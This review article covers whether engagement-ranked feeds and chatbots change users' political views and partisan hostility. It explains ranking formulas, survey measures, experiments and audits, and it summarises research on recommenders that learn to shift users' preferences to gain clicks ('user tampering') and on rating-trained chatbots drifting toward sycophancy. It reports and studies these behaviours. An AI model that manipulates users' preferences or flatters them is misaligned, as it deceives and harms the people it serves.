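# How AI systems that model user behaviour affect political attitudes and partisan hostility

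## How systems model their users, and how partisan hostility is measured

Social media feeds and AI chatbots both adapt to the people who use them. Feeds such as Facebook's and X's order posts by how each user is likely to react to them. A chatbot can draw on earlier conversations with a user, and its developer trains it partly on people's ratings of its answers. Because feeds and chatbots both carry a lot of political content, researchers have asked whether they only reflect users' political views or also change them, and whether they make supporters of rival parties dislike each other more. Much of the research comes from the United States, where two parties dominate and dislike between their supporters has grown since the late 1970s.

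Public debate on the subject tends to conflate three things: what people see, what they think about political issues, and how they feel about the other party. A system can change one without changing the others, so each needs its own measure.

### Ranking by predicted reaction

The simplest feed is chronological and shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Large platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking instead, which orders posts by how likely the user is to react to them, judging by past behaviour. Engagement means recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies, reposts and time spent.

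X's feed is easier to describe than most because the company has published parts of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced a single post through the code released in 2025. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in each of 15 ways. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step adds advertisements.

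The software's data about a user is mostly statistical. X's system sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities of shared interest, and uses the similarity between a user and a post to find posts to show the user and to rank them. This data does not have to include the user's party. If someone often replies to posts about immigration, the system will tend to predict a higher chance that they will reply to the next one, and a count of replies does not distinguish praise from insults.

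The separate probabilities then have to become one number:

score = Σ w_k × P(reaction k)

P(reaction k) is the predicted chance that this user reacts in way k, w_k is the weight the company has set for that reaction, and Σ means the sum over all reactions. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 10, and two posts are candidates for the top of the feed.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
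|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Infuriating | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.52 |

The infuriating post ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the other one. The order depends on the weights. With a reply worth 2 the posts would tie at 0.12, and with anything less the agreeable post would win. So a company can end up promoting anger without anyone there having decided to; it is enough that someone decided replies were valuable. (The tenfold ratio is realistic: JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's August 2026 code, gives the same one.)

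The weights multiply the predicted chances that the user viewing the feed will react to a post in particular ways. Other people's existing replies affect the post's score only by changing those predictions, so a thousand replies do not add ten thousand points.

Weights can also be negative. The code that X released in January 2026 lowers a post's score for predicted blocks, mutes and reports, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. If the infuriating post also had a 0.02 chance of drawing a "not interested" click, and that click had a weight of −20, its score would fall from 0.52 to 0.12, below the agreeable post's. Outsiders usually cannot do this calculation for a real feed. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 weights, all set to zero by default, with the working values stored elsewhere. Platforms also change their weights often, according to Knight First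 Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

The example assumes that infuriating posts draw more replies, but the evidence for this is mixed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite several studies in which toxic posts, or posts hostile to the other side, drew more engagement. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that hostile political posts on X drew no more engagement than moderate ones, though political posts overall drew more than non-political posts.

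### How a chatbot comes to fit its users

Chatbots adapt by two routes, memory and training, and the two differ in whom they affect.

A product with memory stores notes from each user's past conversations, or the conversations themselves, and adds the relevant parts to the text the model processes before it answers that user. The underlying model stays the same. If a user mentioned in March that she volunteers for a Republican candidate, that remark can be part of the input when she asks about a tax bill in October, and her answer may differ from the one her Democratic neighbour gets.

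Training on ratings changes the chatbot for everyone who uses it. People mark answers as good or bad, or pick the better of two. The company trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Like the feed, the chatbot is therefore optimised for people's predicted reactions. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training will push the chatbot towards sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A chatbot with this tendency can also have a record of the user's politics.

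### Opinions, identity and hostility

An issue attitude is a person's view on a policy or a current political event, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Party identity is a sense of belonging to a party, similar to belonging to a religion or supporting a football club. Affective polarisation is how much more a person dislikes and distrusts the other party's supporters than their own party's.

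Hostility between people can easily be out of proportion to their disagreement over policy. University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization* gives the example of two people who hold nearly the same positions on taxes and immigration but still think each other untrustworthy or a threat. Two old friends can also argue about abortion every week and still like each other. The same may be true of the country as a whole. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Glossary*, Americans are arguably no further apart in ideology than in the recent past, but they think worse of the other side.

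Researchers usually measure partisan hostility with a feeling thermometer. In the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 meaning no feeling either way. The thermometer gap is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60, as does someone who rates them 100 and 40. The second person is much less cold towards the other party, so it helps to look at the two ratings separately as well.

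Researchers make several decisions when turning the answers into a national figure, and these affect the result. In *America's Political Pulse*, Iyengar, Lelkes and Westwood (2023) count "leaners", people who lean towards a party without firmly identifying with it, as partisans. They drop pure independents and subtract each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. They also remove anyone who rates the other party above their own, which can only raise the average. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, leave out leaners.

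Ratings also depend on how the question is worded and whether an interviewer asks it. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that in 2024 people who spoke to an ANES interviewer gave the other party an average of 26, while those who filled in the survey by themselves gave ratings 6 to 8 points lower. Respondents apparently soften their answers when speaking to an interviewer. The article also warns that a question about "the Democratic Party" may bring to mind leaders and activists rather than ordinary Democrats. Questions about people tend to get warmer answers. In Polarization Research Lab's *Election 2024 Report*, Republicans gave Democrats, as people, an average of 30.3. A rating of 20 is cold, but the thermometer alone cannot establish that it amounts to hatred.

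Many researchers therefore add questions about social distance, such as how comfortable a person would be with a friend from the other party, or with a child marrying one of its supporters. The answers are only loosely related to thermometer ratings, since someone may detest a party and still be happy to have dinner with its voters. Stray and colleagues combined thermometer ratings and comfort with cross-party friendship into a single index.

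### The American trend

In the 2024 ANES, the newest in the series, partisans rated their own party 70.1 on average and the other party 20.6, a gap of 49.5 points. The University of Arizona's figures for 1978 are 70.7 and 48.0, a gap of 22.7. People's ratings of their own party hardly changed over those 46 years, so practically all of the growth in the gap comes from lower ratings of the other party.

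That is a rise of 26.8 points, or just under 0.6 a year. Boxell and colleagues find almost the same slope, 5.6 points a decade, in data ending in 2020. Their levels are higher (27.4 in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020) because they exclude leaners, so the difference between their 2020 figure and Arizona's 2024 figure is not evidence that hostility has fallen.

Researchers often compare effects with the annual rise of 0.6 points. When Stray and colleagues found that altered feeds had narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, they described this as reversing two and a half years of the national trend. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the rise has been uneven, and Boxell and colleagues caution that their straight line only summarises the average change.

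There is no newer ANES figure, but other surveys show a similar trend. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, found in June 2026 that Democrats and Republicans both distrusted the opposing partisans in their own states more than they had in autumn 2024. The survey measured trust, so its results cannot extend the thermometer series.

### Reading an experiment

Hostility rose over decades when many other things also changed, so the trend alone is not evidence that feeds or chatbots were a cause. To test for one, researchers randomly assign some participants to a treatment group, whose feed or chatbot they alter, and the rest to a comparison group, which keeps the ordinary version. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the alteration is the likely reason.

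Piccardi and colleagues ran two such experiments in parallel on X in the summer of 2024. In one, with 727 participants, a browser extension moved hostile and antidemocratic political posts far down the treatment group's feeds for a week. Afterwards, that group rated people from the other party 2.1 points warmer than the comparison group did. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the data are reasonably compatible with a true effect close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

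Studies use different scales, so researchers often compare effects by dividing each one by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a sample. In 1978 the SD of the thermometer gap was 26.7 points. The 28.9-point rise that Boxell and colleagues measured up to 2020 is therefore 1.08 SD, and an effect of 2.7 points would be about 0.1 SD. An SD figure only makes sense alongside its measure. Stray and colleagues report reductions of 0.027 SD and 1.5 points, but these can't be converted into each other because the first is for their combined index and the second is for the thermometer gap alone.

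### Four claims inside one

The statement that feeds or chatbots polarise people contains four separate claims:

1. The system changes what people see or read.
2. That change alters their issue attitudes.
3. That change alters their hostility towards the other party.
4. The effect lasts, and adds up over months and years.

Evidence that a system affects exposure, political opinions or partisan hostility does not establish that it affects the other two. An audit, which records what a live system shows to real or artificial users, can establish that a feed favours angry posts, but not whether those posts changed anyone's mind. Exposure can change without any visible effect on attitudes. In the large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, researchers removed reshared posts, cut back like-minded sources or restored a chronological feed, and Stray and colleagues summarise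 the results for polarisation and other political attitudes as null. Effects on opinions and hostility can also differ. Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment on X's feed that found mixed results for political opinions and no change in affective polarisation.

Whether effects add up is the hardest of the four to settle. In the second experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, a week of extra hostile posts cooled feelings towards the other party by about 2.5 points. Eleven weeks at that rate would match the entire fall in other-party warmth between 1978 and 2024. People who spend years on X do not change that much that quickly, so the effect must level off or fade, or else part of it was a passing mood. Ten days of data are too few to tell which. Some reactions do seem to be brief. Participants who saw more hostile posts reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but the difference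 was no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

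## The difference between reflecting a preference and changing it

A feed reflects a person's preference if they would have wanted the same things after using a different system, and changes it if they would have wanted something else. For example, a man might click mostly on partisan posts after two years on a feed with engagement-based ranking. The ranking changed his preference if two years on a chronological feed would have left him a moderate. This is hard to determine because nobody can observe the same man after two years on each feed.

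The answer also depends on what the algorithm is compared with. A chronological feed, a newspaper or no social media at all might each have shaped the man differently. In *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2024), the political scientist Henry Farrell describes how he and Cosma Shalizi asked whether Americans' beliefs would be similarly polarised if Facebook and Twitter had not started using engagement-maximising algorithms around 2012. Their rough answer is that beliefs plausibly would be, because people tend to look for evidence for what they already think. This thought experiment can't supply an estimate, but it makes the right comparison, between the same country with and without the algorithms.

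### Why click records cannot decide

Suppose partisan posts make up 60% of a user's clicks in January and 75% in June. This rise could occur whether or not the user's taste changed.

| | Partisan share of feed | Click rate on partisan posts | Click rate on other posts | Partisan share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| June, if her taste is fixed | 67% | 30% | 20% | 75% |
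| June, if her taste has moved | 50% | 45% | 15% | 75% |

A user may start clicking on more partisan posts for either of two reasons. Her taste may be unchanged, and the system now shows her more of these posts because it has learned that she clicks on them more readily than on others. Or her taste may have changed, so that she reacts differently to the same mix of posts.

A user may click on more partisan posts because her taste has changed or because the platform has shown her more of them. If the posts were otherwise alike, the platform could tell these cases apart by comparing the share of partisan posts she clicked before and after. In a real feed the posts change too, and a system that gets better at picking the partisan posts she likes will raise her click rate without any change in her taste. Even if her taste did change, the click records can't identify whether the cause was the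 feed, an election campaign or a new relationship.

Quite different people can also have identical records. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have each clicked the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system cannot distinguish them, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click an article about federal politics.

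Figures for a whole platform are also hard to interpret because users join and leave. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish a change in who uses a system from a change in what a given user is interested in. If inflammatory posts drive moderates away, the average remaining user is more partisan even though nobody has changed their mind.

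An experiment can test whether a feed reflects people's preferences or changes them. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of two feeds for some months and then offer everyone the same menu of posts. If partisan posts got 75% of the clicks in one group and 60% in the other, the feeds must have caused the difference, provided that similar people dropped out of each group. If partisan posts got 75% in both groups, the choice of feed made no difference, though something else may have affected both groups.

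*Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on two political issues that randomised how partisan video recommendations were. Just under 9,000 people chose what to watch on a copy of YouTube's interface. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes, a result that click records could not have shown. The experiments could not rule out effects from long exposure, or on small groups of vulnerable people.

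### Exposure, follows, beliefs and wants

A rise in partisan clicks can come from four kinds of change. A user's exposure changes when her feed begins to carry more posts about immigration. Her network changes when she follows a commentator the feed recommended, and that choice can outlast the algorithm that prompted it. Her beliefs change when she comes to think that crime near the border has risen. Her preferences change only when she comes to care more about immigration than about her previous concerns, or to enjoy partisan content for its own sake.

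Beliefs and wants are the hardest to distinguish. A person who learns something alarming may click differently while still wanting, as before, to be safe. A same-menu test would register a difference, but researchers would need to ask about her beliefs to interpret it. Clicks also don't always reflect wants. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call it a mistake to assume that what users do reveals what they want.

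The formal literature mostly lacks these distinctions. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. So the "preferences" that change in a simulation are usually whatever determines the user's next click.

### Why a system might gain by changing its users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximise clicks can get more of them by showing users what they like. It can also "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". Russell says people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click, so a click-maximising algorithm can learn to push users towards extremes even if nobody at the company intends it. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

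The system gains from users who reliably click. Predictability alone is not enough, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. The gain is also delayed, and a small invented example shows how much depends on that delay.

A moderate clicks mixed content 30% of the time and partisan content 20% of the time. Each session of partisan content has a 5% chance of converting the moderate into a partisan, who clicks partisan content 50% of the time. If the system always shows partisan content, the chance that the user is still a moderate in session t is 0.95^(t−1), so

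expected clicks in session t = 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.95^(t−1)

This is 0.2 in the first session and rises towards 0.5 as conversion becomes more likely. The totals below add up the sessions. The last row uses 0.1% instead of 5%.

| Sessions | Chance of conversion per session | Clicks, always mixed | Clicks, always partisan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 5% | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| 40 | 0.1% | 12.0 | 8.2 |

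The clicks lost at the start can be recovered over 40 sessions but not over 10, and the switch comes at the 19th session. A myopic system, which counts only the next click, would never show this user partisan content, because its 20% chance of a click is lower than the alternative's 30%. A long-horizon system, which counts clicks over many future sessions, would show it if the system could learn the pattern.

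Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether Q-learning, a standard algorithm that works out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time, would learn such a pattern. It showed simulated users 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking each of the other two kinds. Each post from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking their own side's posts, up to 75%.

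With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked, and afterwards collected more clicks on left-wing ones. It learned to exploit this polarising effect with every type of user except centrists. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Under their definition, a system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

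Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation as an assumption, citing studies in which exposure to the other side hardened people's views. They describe their version of the effect as greatly simplified. They found that if users respond this way, an ordinary algorithm can learn to exploit it.

### The doubt about present systems

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff, posting as zdgroff, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences to make them more predictable, as Russell describes, but doubted that existing systems do. Freitas-Groff argued that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would probably be lost in noise and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like to click.

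The last row of the table is an example of this. Showing the moderate partisan content once immediately loses the system 0.1 of a click. If that converts them with 39 sessions left, the system gains at most 0.2 × 39 = 7.8 clicks compared with showing mixed content. At a 5% chance of conversion, the expected gain is 0.39 of a click, well above the loss. At 0.1%, it is 0.008, which is less than a tenth of the loss and would be very hard for an algorithm to detect among all the other reasons people click or don't. Over 40 sessions, always showing partisan content gets more clicks than mixed content only if the conversion chance is above roughly 2.2%.

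The objection does depend on how far ahead the system looks. Even at 0.1%, partisan content has drawn more clicks in total after about 875 sessions, or nearly two and a half years of daily use. But to favour it for this reason, a system would have to count clicks that far ahead, and its developers would need some way to learn from results that take so long to appear.

One commenter on the post said that Facebook had already experimented with a long-horizon method for deciding which notifications to send, so the incentive could exist in a real product. Ozzie Gooen argued that news channels seem to change people's preferences, so an algorithm that steers people to them probably does too. zdgroff replied that this would take prolonged exposure, and that if a system had to recommend many videos to achieve it, the direct effect of those recommendations on clicks would have to be much larger than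 their effect on the person. Gooen did not find prolonged exposure hard to believe, since people spend a lot of time on YouTube and get many recommendations for the same clusters of videos.

A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation for what Russell describes, which is that people click on extreme political content, so a click-maximising system shows it to them. If the moderate in the invented case clicked partisan content 35% of the time instead of 20%, a myopic system would show it at every session, and conversions would follow as a by-product. The user would end up in the same place, even though the system gained nothing from moving them there. reallyeli suggested distinguishing the two explanations by having an algorithm choose between a post that is likely to be clicked and one that is less likely to be clicked but polarises those who click it. Only a system that benefits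 from changing people would choose the second.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical still. Shah argues that social media companies' strong incentive to train systems that keep people on their platforms is a good reason to raise the hypothesis, but not enough to conclude that it is true. On a question this complicated, Shah would trust even middling data over the theory.

That seems right about Russell's specific mechanism. The incentive exists in theory, and long-horizon training has become more common, but nobody in this exchange could name a deployed feed that gave up clicks to change its users' preferences. The concern that feeds change preferences as a by-product is separate and does not require the system to plan.

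### Estimating a shift before it happens

A company that wanted to avoid changing its users' preferences would need to know how a new feed would affect them before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate this.

A list of numbers, x, describes each item of content, and another list of the same length, u, describes a user's preferences. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives u · x, the value of the item to that user. At each step, the system shows the user several items. The user picks one and is more likely to pick an item with a higher value. Their preferences may then change.

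Preferences can't be observed directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict choices from a user's history by first estimating the user's current preferences. To predict well, the network had to learn how preferences change. It can then simulate a user's future preferences and choices under an unreleased feed by estimating the preferences, simulating a choice, adding that choice to the history and repeating.

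The next problem is to say which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid answering directly. They name some "safe shifts", paths that they trust not to be especially harmful, and measure how far a system takes people from them:

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ]

x_t is the item the user picked at step t, u_t is the user's preferences at that step under the system, and u_t^safe is what those preferences would have been on the safe path. E is the average over chance, and Σ adds up the steps. If a user now values her chosen posts at 0.8 each, but would have valued them at 0.3 on the safe path, each step adds 0.5. If she would have come to value them at 0.8 on the safe path too, each step adds nothing, however much her preferences have changed.

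Carroll and colleagues used two safe paths for a user's preferences. The first keeps the initial preferences fixed, which is crude because people change their minds for good reasons. The second is the path preferences would take if a recommender showed items at random. They call this the "natural" shift and treat it as an approximation to having no recommender. But a random feed is an odd standard for what is natural, and it still depends on what people have posted.

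The researchers tested this on simulated users because they could check the estimates against the true preferences only in simulation. The table gives the total value of the users' choices, measured first by the preferences they had at the time and then by the two safe standards.

| System | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
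| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by shifting users' preferences. The content it showed them had a value of 7.49 under their shifted preferences but a slightly negative value, −0.08, under their initial ones, a distance of 7.57. The myopic system also shifted users' preferences, with a distance of 3.72.

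The penalised systems were rewarded during training for choices that the user would also have valued on the safe paths. With the penalty, the long-horizon system stayed close to both paths. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by 30%, to below what the plain myopic system achieved, and a company that depends on engagement would notice a fall of that size.

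The learned model of users ranked the systems correctly but underestimated how bad the worst one was. When the researchers trained an unpenalised long-horizon system entirely on the learned model, that model gave it a combined score of 7.17 on the three measures, while its true score was 3.36. The penalised system received an estimated score of 15.15, close to its true score of 15.52. Overestimating the worst system's score is a drawback in a safety check because it makes that system look safer than it is.

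As with user tampering, the incentive was built into the simulation. Carroll and colleagues made simulated users choose less randomly in certain regions of preference space, so that a system would benefit from steering them there. They say that not all real settings will have this property. They also noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

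### When the system can influence its own target

The penalty does not determine which preferences a system should serve if a person's preferences change. Developers usually train an AI system to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, and they treat the rule as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the scores as depending on the person's state of mind, which can change and which the system can affect.

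In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would score the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up the scores as Bob gives them breaks even after two exposures and is ahead from the third. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, because the original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he were to become a believer, while the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing.

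Carroll and colleagues say a system has influenced someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person in this way.

A shorter planning horizon helps keep a system from changing users' preferences in two ways. The system can't carry out a ten-step plan if it plans only five steps ahead, and it has less time to make up for any initial losses from changing someone. But a short horizon can also cause a system to ignore later harm. Clickbait earns a click today but damages the user's trust in later recommendations, and a system that optimizes only for today's clicks will keep serving it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

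They then compared eight definitions of alignment, each specifying what it means for a system to act on a person's preferences when those preferences can change.

| What the system should maximise | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences the person has then | Rewards moving people to preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction with the whole history, by the person's final preferences | Ignores every earlier objection, so any influence is fine if the person ends up pleased |
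| Satisfaction by the person's initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in, or make later selves miserable for the sake of an old wish |
| Satisfaction by the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on that path, and can still push them off it |
| Satisfaction at each moment, but only by means that leave preferences on their natural course | May leave the system with almost nothing that it is allowed to do |
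| The next reaction only | Still permits clickbait, and makes for a less capable system |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences declared to be correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| Improvements that every possible version of the person would accept over having no system | Where the versions disagree enough, only doing nothing qualifies |

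The drawback of serving initial preferences is the least obvious. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial preference would make him a poet, which would change that preference, and would keep encouraging him while he suffered.

The paper links the standard way of training chatbots to the second definition, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. This would help explain sycophancy. Training on partisans' ratings raises further problems, which are discussed with the evidence on chatbots.

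These proofs use small examples to show that each definition can fail, but they don't show how often the failures would occur. They also assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences respond to it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens the conclusion, because even perfect knowledge would not settle which version of a person's preferences the system should serve.

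### How a myopic system moves people anyway

X's published ranking code, as described earlier, scores each post by users' predicted reactions to it. Such a system can still change its users through a feedback loop. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe three links in this loop: what people engage with affects what the system shows them, what it shows them affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The algorithm sets only the first link, while human psychology and the rest of society determine the other two.

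According to the paper, each link in the loop from clicks to recommendations to political views and back to clicks probably exists, though the effects vary with the setting and may be small. But studies of the separate links measure different things, so researchers can't simply combine their results to show the whole loop. The paper proposes three experiments on one platform, using the same measures throughout. In the first, a browser extension would click on extreme videos in the background to see how the recommendations respond. In the second, researchers would alter the recommendations and survey people's views. In the third, they would follow the same people to see whether those whose views had changed also clicked differently.

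Mathematical models show how strong such a loop could be if nothing held it back. In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, a user's liking for an item runs from −1 to 1. Each time users see something they like, their preferences move towards it, and each time they see something they dislike, their preferences move away:

new preferences ∝ p + η (p · q) q

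Here p is the user's preferences, q is the item, p · q is how much the user likes it, and η sets how fast the preferences change. The sign ∝ means the result is rescaled to its original length. Suppose η is 0.1 and the system keeps showing the same kind of post to someone who likes it mildly, at 0.2. After 10 posts the liking is 0.47, and after 20 it is 0.81. Someone who began at −0.2 would be at −0.81 after 20 posts.

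In this model, even a simple recommender can shift a user's preferences towards almost anything they already mildly like by showing it repeatedly. Personalisation isn't necessary for polarisation either. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work with similar dynamics in which the population splits into two camps even though everyone sees the same content. They also show that a recommender can hold someone's preferences roughly still by mixing its recommendations, if it has enough variety to choose from and knows, or can work out, the person's initial preferences.

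A myopic system can also come to shape people because of how it is selected. Krueger and colleagues trained several simulated recommenders side by side, periodically replacing the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. None of the recommenders took account of the future, but those that happened to make their users easier to predict did better and were copied. Recommenders trained this way changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more. A platform that tried several versions of its feed and kept whichever had the most engagement after a month might be doing something similar, even if no one asked for a long-horizon system.

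Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the recommenders among separate groups of users, so that no recommender would benefit from the changes it had caused. The fix worked in simple tests but not in their simulation of content recommendation.

### Users who resist

In most of these models people are passive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, let them push back. A user's opinion runs from −1 (against some proposal) to 1 (in favour). After each click, the new opinion is a weighted average of three things:

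new opinion = α × original opinion + β × latest opinion + (1 − α − β) × the item's position

Without a click, only the original and the latest opinion count, so the user drifts back towards where they began. Suppose someone starts at −1 and the platform keeps recommending items at +1, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. If they click every time, their opinion settles at 0.25, mildly in favour. If they click less and less and finally stop, it returns to −1. Users can also click less only when they notice that they have drifted too far, which keeps them within the limit they have set while they still get some use out of the platform.

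This encouraging result depends in good part on the assumption that people return to their original views once they stop clicking. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, people don't return on their own, so a change lasts until new content reverses it. To resist, users must also notice that their views are drifting, which is hard if the drift feels like learning.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users who each have a degree of "stubbornness" and friends who influence them, and creators who adjust their content to suit their audience. A recommender that always serves the closest match to a user's opinion produces clusters of like-minded creators, and the clustering is stronger when recommendations have more weight in people's opinions. Taking account of the views in a user's wider social network reduces the clustering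 but somewhat lowers satisfaction.

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated people taking some of their choices from a recommender that was regularly retrained on those choices. They based the simulations on the Amazon purchases of 1,021 people and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. When the researchers compared the end points of different simulations, people who relied more on recommendations could appear to consume a wider variety of things. But when the researchers held that reliance constant and followed people over time, variety fell with every recommender they tried. A one-off comparison can therefore get the direction wrong. The data cover shopping and music rather than politics, and they record what people consumed, which may narrow without any change in what they would enjoy.

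### What the simulations assume

The models differ on what happens when a left-wing user reads a right-wing post. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the user becomes more attached to the left. The same happens in Dean and Morgenstern's model if the user dislikes the post. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, a user who clicks on the post moves to the right, whether or not they liked it. Adding more posts from the other side to a feed would therefore make users more partisan in some of these models and more moderate in others. Further simulation cannot settle which model is right, because each team chose in advance how its simulated users would respond to posts.

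The models also differ in their assumptions about what people click. Schüepp and colleagues assume that users engage most with content close to their own opinion. If people also reply to posts that infuriate them, a recommender that maximises engagement would produce a different feed, and possibly different opinions.

The simulations are more useful for showing which quantities matter. In the invented case of the moderate, the outcome depended on the chance of conversion and the number of sessions. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, it depends on the pull of a person's original views. Experiments can try to measure these quantities, but none of the models includes how people feel about supporters of the other party. When a simulated user moves from mixed to partisan content, their reading has changed, and perhaps their opinions, but the model doesn't show whether they now dislike those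 supporters.

### When influence is objectionable

Changing what people want is not wrong in itself. Teachers and therapists do it as part of their work, and Krueger and colleagues point out that nobody should want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. The scores in Bob's case don't show whether the change was wrong either. If the case involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated the first lesson but loved all the rest, the scores would be the same, yet most people would think the system had helped him. Carroll and colleagues (2024) also note that a different story with an identical mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable.

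The difference must come from facts that the scores leave out, such as whether the system informed or deceived Bob, whether he could have seen what was happening and declined, and why the change occurred. If a feed makes a moderate more partisan because partisans click more, the reason for the change has no bearing on whether his new views are better. That is objectionable even if he is now content, because the feed also produced his contentment.

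Changes in preference are harder to judge when they are a by-product. If a feed that ignores its long-term effects on users makes one of them more partisan, it is difficult to call the result manipulation, because the system was not optimizing for that change. But the user has still changed, and a company that knew about the effect and left the feed alone would bear some responsibility for it. The views he would have held without the feed are not a neutral standard either, since he might have got the same opinions from talk radio.

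All eight definitions of alignment are also based on the preferences of the person who uses the system. That may be enough for recommending music, but partisan hostility affects other people too. A man may be happy with his new opinions even if they have led his sister to stop inviting him to dinner.

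## Audits of what personalised feeds show people

Audits record what live feeds show people, whereas the simulations in the previous section rely on assumptions about it. Audits can therefore test the first of the four claims, that a system changes what people see. Audits of Twitter, X and TikTok have mostly found that it does, often by favouring angrier or more hostile posts. Audits of YouTube have found that viewers' own choices matter more than the recommender.

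### Three designs

One audit design compares a real person's ranked feed with their chronological feed at the same moment, so any difference must come from the platform's selection. On X, that selection includes adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow as well as ordering posts. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed indirectly, since people often follow accounts that the ranked feed introduced to them.

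Researchers can also run artificial accounts, known as sock puppets. Because they decide what each account watches or likes, they can create hundreds of accounts that differ in only one respect, and can imitate kinds of user who would be hard to recruit. These audits record how the platform actually responds to behaviour that the researchers have invented.

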